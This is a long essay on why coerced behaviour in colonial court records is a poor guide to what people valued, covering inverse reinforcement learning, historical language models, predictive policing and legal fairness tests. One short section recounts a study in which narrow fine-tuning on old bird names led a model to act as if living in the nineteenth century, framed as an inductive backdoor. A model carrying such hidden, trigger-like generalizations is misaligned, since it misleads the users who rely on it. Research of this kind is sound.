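The British also gave India the Contract Act of 1872, which is still in force. Section 73 follows the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). It lets the victim of a broken contract recover losses that arise naturally from the breach, or that both parties knew were likely when they made the contract. Lawyers argue about how to apply the section, but it has provoked nothing like the campaign against Section 377.

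Kahn-Freund's scale would predict this contrast between a commercial rule and a criminal one. The two rules also burden people differently. A merchant may suffer a breach one year and commit one the next, and the parties can negotiate their own compensation terms. Section 377 mainly threatened one group, whose members could not negotiate an exemption.

Some colonial commercial laws also left room for local practice. The Negotiable Instruments Act of 1881, which governs documents such as cheques and bills of exchange, preserved local usage for instruments in "an oriental language". This protected the hundi, a bill of exchange that Indian merchants had used for centuries. This exception looks like the sort of adaptation that Berkowitz and colleagues considered receptive, but they classified India as a whole as unreceptive, and a single label for a country can't show which of its imported laws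 people found useful.

The quiet survival of Section 73 doesn't prove that Indians endorse it. Many traders have probably never heard of it, and others settle disputes privately because they can't afford to sue. It would be more persuasive if merchants who knew the rule and could easily have agreed on another repeatedly chose to keep it.

### Why records need dates

An imposed law is, on its own, a poor guide to what the people subject to it valued at the time, and a worse guide to what their descendants think. Section 377 and Section 73 would both be labelled "British colonial legislature", although only Section 377 became the subject of a long public struggle.

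Dates matter even for a single rule. Consensual sex between men was a crime in Delhi in 2008, legal in 2010, a crime again in 2014 and legal in 2019. In July 2024 a new criminal code replaced the Indian Penal Code and omitted Section 377, including the part that the Supreme Court had left in place to punish sex without consent. Critics objected that this left adult men without equivalent protection against rape. A learner that treated the repeal as a rejection of everything the section covered would conclude that Indians no longer wanted to punish such assaults.

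Besides the date of enactment, a learner would need to know when courts applied the rule, when a legislature last reviewed it, and when anyone collected evidence about public opinion. For the herder at the land office, a record marked "colonial ordinance, 1904" doesn't show whether the independent state's parliament ever debated the grazing rule or merely continued it along with everything else. If parliament did debate it, the learner should look at who could vote then and whether the herders had any say.

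## What can a learner infer from behaviour under coercion?

Suppose an inspector counted cattle in 1905, the year after the land ordinance, and found that 88 per cent of households kept their animals off the disputed pasture. Even if thechosen record is accurate, a learner can't infer from it alone whether the households agreed with the ban or feared the fine. Historians could look for petitions or letters that explain the behaviour. If a learner has only the behaviour, inferring the motive is a mathematical problem, and researchers have worked out fairly precisely when it can be solved.

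### Inferring rewards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but nobody knows what numbers to assign to decency. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore infers the reward function from behaviour.

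Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For instance, if every action earns the same reward, then every action is optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a rule of thumb that favoured rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beat the alternatives.

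People don't behave optimally, so many later methods assume that they choose noisily, taking better actions more often than worse ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, show that economists and computer scientists arrived at the same formula:

π(a|x) = exp(Q(x,a)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(Q(x,b)/σ) over every available action b

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation x, Q(x,a) is the action's total value to the person, including its later consequences, and σ is the amount of noise. When σ is close to zero, the person almost always picks the best action, and when it is very large, the person picks almost at random. For any two actions, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals the difference in their values divided by σ, so a learner can infer only differences in value from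 the person's choices.

Economists attribute the noise to things the person knows and the observer doesn't, such as a dry well that forced a herder onto the pasture one afternoon. Machine learning researchers usually treat it as a preference for varied behaviour.

The method can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But those travellers could mostly choose their routes without being punished for it.

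### The official and the subject

A court record contains choices by at least two kinds of demonstrator. The magistrate, an official, decided to give the pasture to the settler and fine the villagers. The villagers, who are subjects, decided whether to keep grazing. Nay's format for legal training data joins a situation, an action and a verdict, so a single entry combines the villager's action with the magistrate's verdict. A learner that reads the whole entry as one demonstration of what "society" values will attribute the magistrate's opinions to the villagers.

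The magistrate's verdicts may not reveal the magistrate's values either, because the officials who enforced colonial law were themselves under pressure. Suppose a magistrate who rules for villagers loses any chance of promotion, a much milder penalty than losing a pasture. The log-odds of a ruling for the settler are then the magistrate's own leaning towards settlers plus the career penalty for ruling the other way, and a learner that sees only the rulings can't tell how much each contributes.

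### Two explanations of the same compliance

For the subjects, let v be how much a household values following the grazing ban, compared with breaking it, when nobody will punish it either way. A negative v means that the household would rather graze. Let s be the expected sanction, which is how much worse off the household expects to be if it breaks the ban. If we measure both in units of the noise, so that σ equals 1, the formula becomes:

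log-odds of compliance = v + s

Compliance of 88 per cent means odds of 88 to 12, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 2. The learner therefore knows that v + s is about 2, and nothing else. Two of the many possible explanations are these:

| Explanation | v | s | Compliance under enforcement | Compliance once enforcement stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households endorse the ban | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
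| Households reject the ban | −1 | 3 | 88% | 27% |

A learner that ignores the sanction in effect sets s to zero and concludes that the households endorse the ban. The mistake is easy to make because the model fits the data perfectly. Rawat and Rust point out that anyone can get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people take it. Doing this for the herders gives exactly the endorsement explanation. The fit is no evidence that the explanation is right, and its predictions can fail as soon as actions have different consequences, as they do when the patrols leave.

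de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes the same kind of mistake with a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccine. An inverse reinforcement learner might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes to split an outcome's value into what it is worth in itself and the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. For the herders these two parts are v and s. If a fine costs a household 6 units and it expects the patrols to catch it half the time, then following the ban saves it 3 units on average, so s is 3. This representation gives the learner somewhere to put the fine, but the learner still needs evidence of how large it was.

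The delay before punishment also makes herders' motives harder to infer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that many methods tacitly assume a demonstrator who cares only about the immediate reward. A fine might arrive weeks after the grazing. A learner that assumes herders don't look that far ahead has to explain their restraint by something they feel at the time, most obviously respect for the ban.

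### Comparing districts

Suppose a neighbouring district has the same ban and the same fine but half as many patrols, so that households there expect to be caught one time in four. The expected sanction is s/2, and 62 per cent of households comply, which gives log-odds of about 0.5. The learner now has two equations:

v + s = 2

v + s/2 = 0.5

Subtracting the second from the first gives s/2 = 1.5, so s = 3 and v = −1. The households reject the ban.

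Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function contains n × k numbers. A complete record of how often people take each action fixes only n × (k − 1) of them, because the frequencies in each situation must add up to one. The remaining n can be anything. But if the learner sees people pursue the same reward in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, it can recover the reward up to a constant. The constant is harmless because it raises the value of every action equally. The learner can also recover the reward this way by observing people who discount the future at two different rates. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether two environments differ enough, and extends the test to three or more.

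Researchers who can choose the environments do better still. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose environments to learn a transferable reward from as few demonstrations as possible. A historian cannot change the number of patrols in 1905, so they have to search the archive for cases where policing varied, perhaps because a police post burned down or a war drew the constables away.

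The calculation for the herders also relied on knowing that households in the second district expected half the sanction. Without that fact, the learner can infer only that the two sanctions differ by 1.5. But if the expected sanction in the second district can't be less than zero, v can't be more than 0.5, which rules out the strong endorsement that the first district seemed to show. If the second district had no enforcement, its log-odds would equal v.

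The inference depends on the sanction that households expected, which may differ from the one in the statute book. Rawat and Rust explain that researchers often make the strong assumption that people's expectations match the true frequencies. Researchers can sometimes avoid this assumption because they already know what people want. One study inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve by assuming, reasonably, that they wanted to win. A learner knows neither the herders' values nor their beliefs, and in the first year of a new court the villagers may have had little idea how often the patrols came.

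Court archives add a further difficulty because they usually list fines, not breaches. Suppose each district has 200 households. In the first, 24 households break the grazing ban and patrols catch 12. In the second, 76 break it and patrols catch 19. A learner that counts only fined households as breaking the ban will calculate compliance of 94 per cent in the first district and 90.5 per cent in the second. The same subtraction then gives an s of about 1 and a v of about 1.8, so the learner concludes that the villagers support a ban they reject. To correct this, the learner would have to divide the number of fines by the chance of being caught, which the archive may not record.

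### When the districts don't share values

All these results assume that people in the two environments have the same values. If the true values are instead v₁ in the heavily policed district and v₂ in the other, a learner that assumes they are equal will estimate v as 2v₂ − v₁. Its error for the first district is then twice the difference between v₁ and v₂.

The households that most resent the ban might move to the district with fewer patrols. The true figures could then be v₁ = 0.5 with a sanction of 1.5, and v₂ = −0.25 with a sanction of 0.75. These produce the same compliance as before, 88 and 62 per cent, so the learner again concludes that v is −1, even though the households in the first district mildly favour the ban.

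Governments also decide where to send police, and a governor would probably send more to the more hostile district. Let v₁ be −2 with a sanction of 4, and v₂ be −1 with a sanction of 2. Compliance is then 88 per cent in the first district and 73 per cent in the second. The learner calculates that s is 2 and v is 0, so it reports that people are indifferent to a ban that both districts reject. This error is probably common in colonial records, and it makes the institution look more acceptable than it was.

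Data from a third district can help, because if values are the same everywhere, the log-odds should rise linearly with the sanction. But they will also rise linearly if hostility rises steadily with policing, so the check can miss the case that matters most. Better evidence comes from comparing a single district before and after a change in enforcement that was unrelated to the herders' opinions.

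Even then, the sanction may have changed the values. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started treating lateness as something they could pay for. If fines had the same effect on herders, v would be lower after the court arrived, and the learner would be estimating the values of people whom the court had changed.

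### Values and biases

Comparing districts can separate values from sanctions, but not from errors of judgment. Suppose an official insists that the herders agreed with the ban but lacked the discipline to keep their cattle away. Let b stand for this supposed weakness, so that the log-odds of compliance are v + b + s. The two districts show that v + b is −1. If b is zero, the herders reject the ban, but if b is −2, then v is 1 and they support it. Data from ten more districts wouldn't separate v from b, because b would be the same in all of them.

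Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's values into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. A system that acts on a reward inferred this way could have an outcome at least half as bad, by the person's true values, as that of the worst possible mistake.

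Armstrong and Mindermann find that it doesn't help a learner to prefer the simplest explanation, as measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. And any sensible explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which the person has exactly opposite values and consistently acts against them. In the mirror image of the explanation for the herders, v is 1 and s is −3, so they like the ban, enjoy paying fines, and always lean towards whatever they like less. This predicts compliance of 88 and 62 per cent, just as the ordinary explanation does.

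People reject the mirror image because they assume that nobody enjoys a fine. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour that observation alone cannot supply. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption about fines, but the claim that herders lack discipline is also a normative assumption, and a much more questionable one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that judgments of rationality differ between cultures. A learner that learned what rational herding looks like from magistrates' reports could therefore use the court's low opinion of the villagers to explain away their resistance.

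An appendix to the paper discusses coercion and more extreme forms of control, such as propaganda and drugs. Three explanations fit someone who behaves one way when free and another way under control. The person may be rational throughout but have different values under control. Or the control may have disabled the person's judgment while happening to push the person towards those values. Or the person's values may never have changed, and the control overrode them. Most observers would choose the last explanation for the villagers, but the villagers' behaviour doesn't rule out the other two.

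Armstrong and Mindermann then define overriding someone's values as putting them in a situation where their behaviour serves those values badly. This definition is too broad to be a test of coercion because, as they acknowledge, it would include merely failing to correct someone's mistakes. They also say their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination, and the lack of it was a large part of what the villagers objected to.

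### Models that leave out the sanction

In practice a learner assumes one behavioural model, such as the noisy-choice formula, rather than considering every possible planner, and relies on that model being close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard models a learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour can't tolerate any. With the noisy-choice model, it still ranks courses of action correctly if it is wrong about the amount of noise, and it still identifies the best one as long as people choose their best action most often.

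But none of the standard models is robust to mistakes about what actions lead to or how heavily people discount the future. A learner that lacks information about the fine makes the first kind of mistake. It predicts that grazing leads to fed cattle, while the herders expect fed cattle and perhaps a fine. Skalse and Abate also show that even with a correct model, the inferred reward may not suit an environment where actions have different consequences. A model could therefore describe the herders accurately under enforcement and still be a poor guide to what they would want without it.

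These results require the inferred reward to give exactly the right best actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead measures how far wrong the inferred reward can be, and finds that very mild mistakes in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses experiments in which wrong behavioural models also led to large errors, though the errors shrank as the models improved. It is therefore worth modelling the sanction, even roughly.

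Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on learners that are wrong about which options people had, an error that can be catastrophic in some cases. Coercion often works by removing options. If the court refused to hear petitions about the pasture, a learner that assumes the villagers could have petitioned will infer from their silence that they were content.

### Learning value systems and norms

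Some recent methods try to learn explicit values from behaviour instead of a single reward. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of values that matter in some domain. The method learns what each value means in that domain, as a score for how well an action serves it, and how much weight each agent gives it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on simulated firefighters and drivers, with the drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

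The method is for agents whose behaviour is "primarily guided by values", so there is no need to ask who might punish them, or by what right. The herders don't fit this description, because the fine (s = 3) influences them more than their opinion of the ban (v = −1) does. If "respect for property" were on the list of values, the method could easily explain their compliance by giving that value a high weight.

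*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. Someone must declare how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. For each demonstrator, the method finds all the rewards consistent with the declared shortfall, then keeps only those that fit every demonstrator. It can succeed without a near-optimal demonstrator if the demonstrations cover enough situations.

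This method is useful when the demonstrators pursue the same goal with different amounts of skill. The magistrate and the villagers had different goals, and the method would treat their conflict over the pasture as a difference in competence. The declared skill levels would then determine whose values prevailed. A developer who declared the trained magistrate nearly optimal and the villagers far from it would give the court authority over the answer, perhaps without noticing.

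Research on learning norms comes closer to the problem of sanctions. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner already knows what an agent would want without constraints. When the agent avoids something it would otherwise do, the learner infers a penalty. In the paper's tests, an agent crossed a grid. It lost 4 points for a straight move and 50 for each forbidden square, move or colour, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. The learner had to infer the hidden penalties from the agent's paths.

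Glazier and colleagues say that such constraints typically come from morals, norms or rules, and their method represents them all as costs. That may be enough for an agent that only has to avoid trouble. But the penalty the method inferred for grazing could reflect conscience, fear of the fine, or both, and it would be the same whether a village council or an occupying army imposed the fine. The method also lets a learner transfer penalties to new settings. If the learner applied this one in a district without a land court, it would impose a rule based on the villagers' fear of the magistrate on people who had never met him.

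Agents can also learn from the sanctions themselves. In *A Learning Agent that Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions in Decentralized Multi-Agent Settings* (2023), Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built simulated agents that can see every punishment in their group. Each agent learns to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and has a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. Norms emerged in these groups and, under some conditions, helped the agents stop free-riding.

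The design assumes that punishments come from members of the group and express its opinion. This holds for the grazing fines that the Nama community imposed in the Richtersveld case, but not for the land court's equally public fines, which expressed the opinion of outsiders. An agent with this design that watched the magistrate at work would classify grazing as something the village disapproved of, and might begin punishing the villagers for it.

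## Do trained models reproduce the values in the records?

A language model trained on the land court's archive learns to predict the text, not to work out why the villagers obeyed. Only experiments can show which of the archive's values it picks up. The cleanest experiment would be to train an ordinary model twice, once with the records of imposed institutions and once without, but training is expensive and the records are hard to find among billions of web pages. Several researchers have instead trained models entirely on old text.

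### Models trained only on old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest of these models. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English from before 1931. The sources include newspapers, patents and case law, so they may well include the published judgments of colonial courts. Levine and colleagues also trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages. It scored higher on tests of knowledge, but its lead shrank by about half when they left out questions that made no sense in 1930.

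Talkie shows some influence from after its period. It can give some details of the Second World War, presumably because some of its training documents had wrong dates or later additions. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned it for conversation on old etiquette and letter-writing manuals, but they also used Anthropic's Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. Any politeness Talkie shows about a colonised people may therefore come from Claude.

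Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern influence out of fine-tuning. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They accepted a fine-tuning answer only if its words came from a period document, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". The model still knew about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the catalogue dated some journals by the year the series began, which let in later material. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could also have leaked in, and would be difficult to detect.

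About 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library. Debates in the British Parliament make up 0.36 per cent, and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, 0.07 per cent. Any effect of the trials would be hard to find in such a mixture. The main tests also measured language skills and knowledge of events, not values. The best version of the model correctly explained and dated only 6 per cent of the pre-1914 events in the test.

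*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows more clearly what one institution's records can do. Liu trained small models of classical Chinese that had the same design but different sources. One corpus was meant to stop at 1840, and another added later records of the imperial court. The court belonged to the Qing, a dynasty of Manchu conquerors, so it was imposed at least in origin. Liu measured how much less predictable accounts of events after 1840 were to each model than accounts of events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. The ratio was 1.33 without the court records and 1.16 with them, and the two models began to diverge in the 1820s, where those records start.

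The court's records therefore changed what the model could predict. But the test text drew on the same kind of records, so Liu's result shows that the model had learned more about the period, not that it had adopted the court's values.

### Loaded and neutral prompts

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of Poland in 1795, and it regained its independence in 1918. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Library catalogues place 62 per cent of the scanned documents in Austria-Hungary, 23 per cent in the Russian Empire and 6 per cent in the German Empire.

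Most of these documents are newspapers and magazines, so the corpus contains more of what people could publish in Polish under foreign rule than of what foreign officials wrote about them. One of Kocur's filters also removed bilingual gazettes from the Russian period because their text was the messiest in the collection. The models are therefore better evidence about the press of a population under foreign rule than about the files of the institutions imposed on it.

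The largest of the three models has 349 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Kocur prompted the two larger models with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" (Galicia was the Austrian part of Poland). The smaller of the two produced the antisemitic stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger imitated a demographic report and made up the numbers, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one place and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away.

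The phrase already treats Jews as a problem, so almost any model that had learned to imitate these newspapers would continue it in this way. To test the models without such a loaded phrase, Kocur took neutral prompts from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. Of the largest model's 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4 per cent) named such a group. A person then read 32 of the 320, in random order, and judged 3 of them prejudiced. That suggests prejudice in roughly 1 per cent of all the continuations, but with so few readings the true figure could easily be 0.4 or 3 per cent. AI judges didn't settle the matter, because five of them gave rates for a similar set that differed by a factor of six.

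A model can thus reproduce prejudice from its training text, readily when prompted to and apparently seldom otherwise. It is harder to show that the model has adopted the prejudice, because Kocur's models only continue text and researchers cannot question them to distinguish imitation of a newspaper from agreement with it.

Much of this prejudice was in the Polish-language press, so it did not necessarily come from the powers that had divided Poland. People under foreign rule can despise their own neighbours, and a developer who replaced an occupier's files with the population's newspapers would risk teaching a model that contempt instead.

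### Moral judgments from before 1931

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie's moral judgments with those of GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. The researchers began with about 420 survey questions, many of which the polling company Gallup first asked between the 1930s and the 1960s. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. They chose these 44 partly because opinion on them had changed a lot.

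Yakura and colleagues dropped questions that asked for facts or that a model from 1930 couldn't understand. They rewrote the rest as unfinished sentences without moral words, so that the judgment had to come from the model. For instance, a 1936 question about working wives became a statement that a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household is "blank, because blank". They used twelve of the 41 remaining questions and sampled each model's answer to each one 25 times.

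The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve topics. The topics included contraception, the physical punishment of children and marriage between people of different races. On interracial marriage, Talkie answered that such marriages would fail because racial differences prevent harmony. The researchers deliberately chose contested topics and acknowledge that the set isn't a neutral sample, so the result doesn't measure how far moral views have moved since 1930.

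They also checked Talkie against the earliest available polls. Talkie agreed with the public on five of the eight Gallup questions, and coin flips would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The polls are an imperfect check, since they date from after 1930. Still, Talkie's answers differ from a modern model's much more clearly than they match what people of the period thought.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn moral content from old text. It doesn't isolate text that institutions wrote, and none of the twelve topics concerns conquest, land or the right to judge other people.

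In their main experiment, Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people in the United States and Britain to predict one model's answers. Before and after, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale among those who used Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Talkie's users seem to have treated it as evidence about people who lived in 1930, although the researchers warn that it can't establish what those people believed. An office clerk who treated a model of the land court's archive the same way would adopt the magistrate's mistakes about the villagers.

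### Surviving print is not a population

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately models represent the past, using 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Many of the questions specify whose view the model should give. One asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. Basu's own book gives much of the credit to Indians, who had established the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers comes from the report of a colonial education commission in 1882, which credits Macaulay. Choosing that answer would be a small case of inherited error, because the model would be attributing the colonial government's opinion to one of its critics.

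Underwood and colleagues first compared the probabilities that openly available models assigned to different answers, and Talkie did best. When models had to write their own answers, Talkie scored 32.9 on the questions that called for period writing, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. On most of these questions, a genuine period answer would average 90. GPT-5.6 also had more parameters and better training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using old or new text. But it shows that training a model only on old text doesn't by itself make it good at answering as someone from the period would.

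The stronger models still tend to caricature. They make female characters too pious and use "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have. But their answers do depend on whose view they are asked to give. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions of the speaker, its score on the writing questions fell from 68.0 to 54.3. A model that can distinguish Basu's views from the commission's may also be able to distinguish the villagers' views from the magistrate's, if someone asks it to and the villagers left something to learn from.

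Trained models often did not reproduce the values in the records. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Poibeau (2026) separates claims about texts, claims about a period's discourse and claims about its population, and argues that historical language models capture the structure of surviving archives, not what people in the past thought. Talkie's answers about interracial marriage are good evidence that its training text contained similar views. It takes further evidence to show that those views dominated public discussion in 1930, and much more to show that most people held them.

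Newspapers from the colonial Caribbean rarely mentioned most of the people who lived there. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) used software to identify the people mentioned in thousands of English-language issues, mostly from 1770 to the 1870s. Of the 601,468 people it found, it classed 8,525, or 1.4 per cent, as non-white, although most inhabitants of the colonies were of African descent. The count is rough because the software assumed that people were white unless a keyword indicated otherwise, but no plausible correction would bring it near the real proportion. The paper also found that the newspapers applied conventional gender stereotypes only to white people. A model that treated these newspapers as evidence of how Caribbean people in general viewed women would be learning what white colonists printed about white women.

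Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, written by the makers of another family of historical models, Ranke-4B, accepts the point and warns that such models may reproduce colonial hierarchies. The danger is greatest for errors inherited from the records, because a model can reproduce an archive accurately and still misrepresent the people the archive left out.

### Old names for birds

A record can also influence a model without containing any moral opinion. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with names from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America* (completed in 1838). Ornithologists have since replaced these names. Afterward, the fine-tuned model often behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph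 as a major recent invention.

Betley and colleagues got a similar result with the former German names of cities now in countries such as Poland and the Czech Republic. A model that learned to use these names sometimes answered other questions as if it were in the Germany of the 1910s to 1940s.

The likely explanation is that the model had learned in pretraining which names, facts and opinions go together. A nineteenth-century speaker would use the old bird names, so imitating such a speaker was an easy way to do the new task, and it led the model to repeat other facts and opinions from that century too.

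Old land registers consist largely of names. If a developer fine-tuned a model only on the land court's register, to help with transcription, the model might start to sound like a colonial clerk in other conversations. That would be inherited content, even though the register contains no offensive sentences. But Betley and colleagues trained on old names alone, and a developer who mixed the register with plenty of modern text would probably see a weaker effect. The clerk's opinions would also have come from the pretraining data, and the register would only have brought them out.

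### Police records

Researchers have argued about tainted records in policing for longer than in language modelling. Most of the police forces involved answer to elected governments, so they aren't imposed institutions as colonial courts were, but some of their records come from conduct that courts or investigators found unlawful.

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford examined predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. They identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed such software while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful police practices. In nine of these, they found signs that the software could have drawn on records from the unlawful period. They could rarely prove it, because police forces and vendors disclosed so little about the data.

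*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, explains why such software may never correct a bad start. The software works like a draw from an urn with, say, 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day the software draws a ball, and the police patrol that neighbourhood. If they find a crime, the software returns the ball with another of the same colour. Otherwise, it returns only the ball it drew.

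If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the police still find more of it in the red one because they go there more often, and red's expected share stays at 60 per cent however long the process runs. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its share drifts towards 100 per cent. The software treats a record of where the police went as a record of where crime was, which is inherited error. A patrol plan based on the land court's fines would have the same flaw.

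Kristian Lum and William Isaac found something similar with real records in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran a published policing algorithm on drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

A field trial in Los Angeles was more reassuring. P. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues reported in 2018 that the ethnic make-up of arrests was much the same on days when police followed the algorithm as on days when they followed human analysts. Some of the researchers had helped found the company that sold the software. A more basic limitation is that the analysts also relied on police records, so the trial couldn't detect a bias they shared with the algorithm.

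Much of this software is no longer used. Chicago dropped its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using the PredPol system in 2020. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. The company closed at the end of that year. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places. Amnesty International reported that same month that almost three-quarters of police forces in Britain were using some form of predictive policing.

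### Risk scores for Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canadian federal prisons, objected to five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled 7–2 that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known for years that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners and had not done the research to find out.

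Ewert had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk that Indigenous prisoners posed, so the court didn't hold that the scores were wrong, and he lost his constitutional claims. The case is therefore about a risk of inherited error. It matters in practice because it made the institution using a tool responsible for checking it. A similar duty would require the land office to test its model's claims about village custom before relying on them.

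Ewert could win only on accuracy under that statute. Some Indigenous people also argue that Canadian courts and prisons have no rightful authority over nations that never agreed to it. Better scores would not address that argument, which is about an inherited lack of authority.

### Tests on Indian legal data

Indian courts still work within a legal system that Britain largely created, so their records are a useful place to look for inherited values. The existing tests measure unequal treatment. *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (2023), by Sahil Girhepuje and colleagues, describes a model trained to predict bail decisions from Hindi court documents. The researchers used demographic parity, which a model meets if it predicts bail equally often for two groups. They found a gap of 0.237 between features associated with Hindus and those associated with Muslims, where zero means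 no gap.

The cause of such a gap is hard to identify. Judges may have treated Muslims differently, the police may have brought different kinds of cases against them, or the model may have picked up an accidental pattern. In *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, Elliott Ash and colleagues analysed millions of criminal cases and found that judges did not, on average, favour defendants of their own religion. This is evidence against the first explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Hindu and Muslim judges could share a bias against the same group.

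*InSaAF* (2024), by Yogesh Tripathi and colleagues, tested language models more directly. The researchers asked the models whether a law applied to a described situation, and varied the identity of the person involved. They combined accuracy and consistency across identities into a single score. Fine-tuning on such questions improved the scores of two of Meta's Llama models.

A model can pass tests like these and still apply an imposed rule. A model that applied Section 377, the colonial law against same-sex relations, equally to Hindus and Muslims would look fair by religion. So would a land-office model that told every herder, whatever their religion or caste, that common grazing creates no property rights. These tests can detect inherited discrimination between the groups they compare, but not a bad rule applied equally to everyone.

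### A direct test on contested legal records

There seems to be no published experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without the judgments of an imposed court and then compares their views of right and wrong. *ProgressGym* (2024), a collection of historical text for alignment research, could provide some of the material for one, since it includes legal and administrative documents. But the only details required for each document are its year, source dataset and text, so a researcher might have to work out which institution wrote it and whom that institution ruled.

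The comparison would need both neutral and loaded questions, including some that vary who takes land from whom. A difference between the two models' advice would be evidence of inherited content. To detect inherited error, researchers would also need independent evidence of what the affected population valued. Comparing the models' answers could not test for inherited lack of authority, because that depends on the court.

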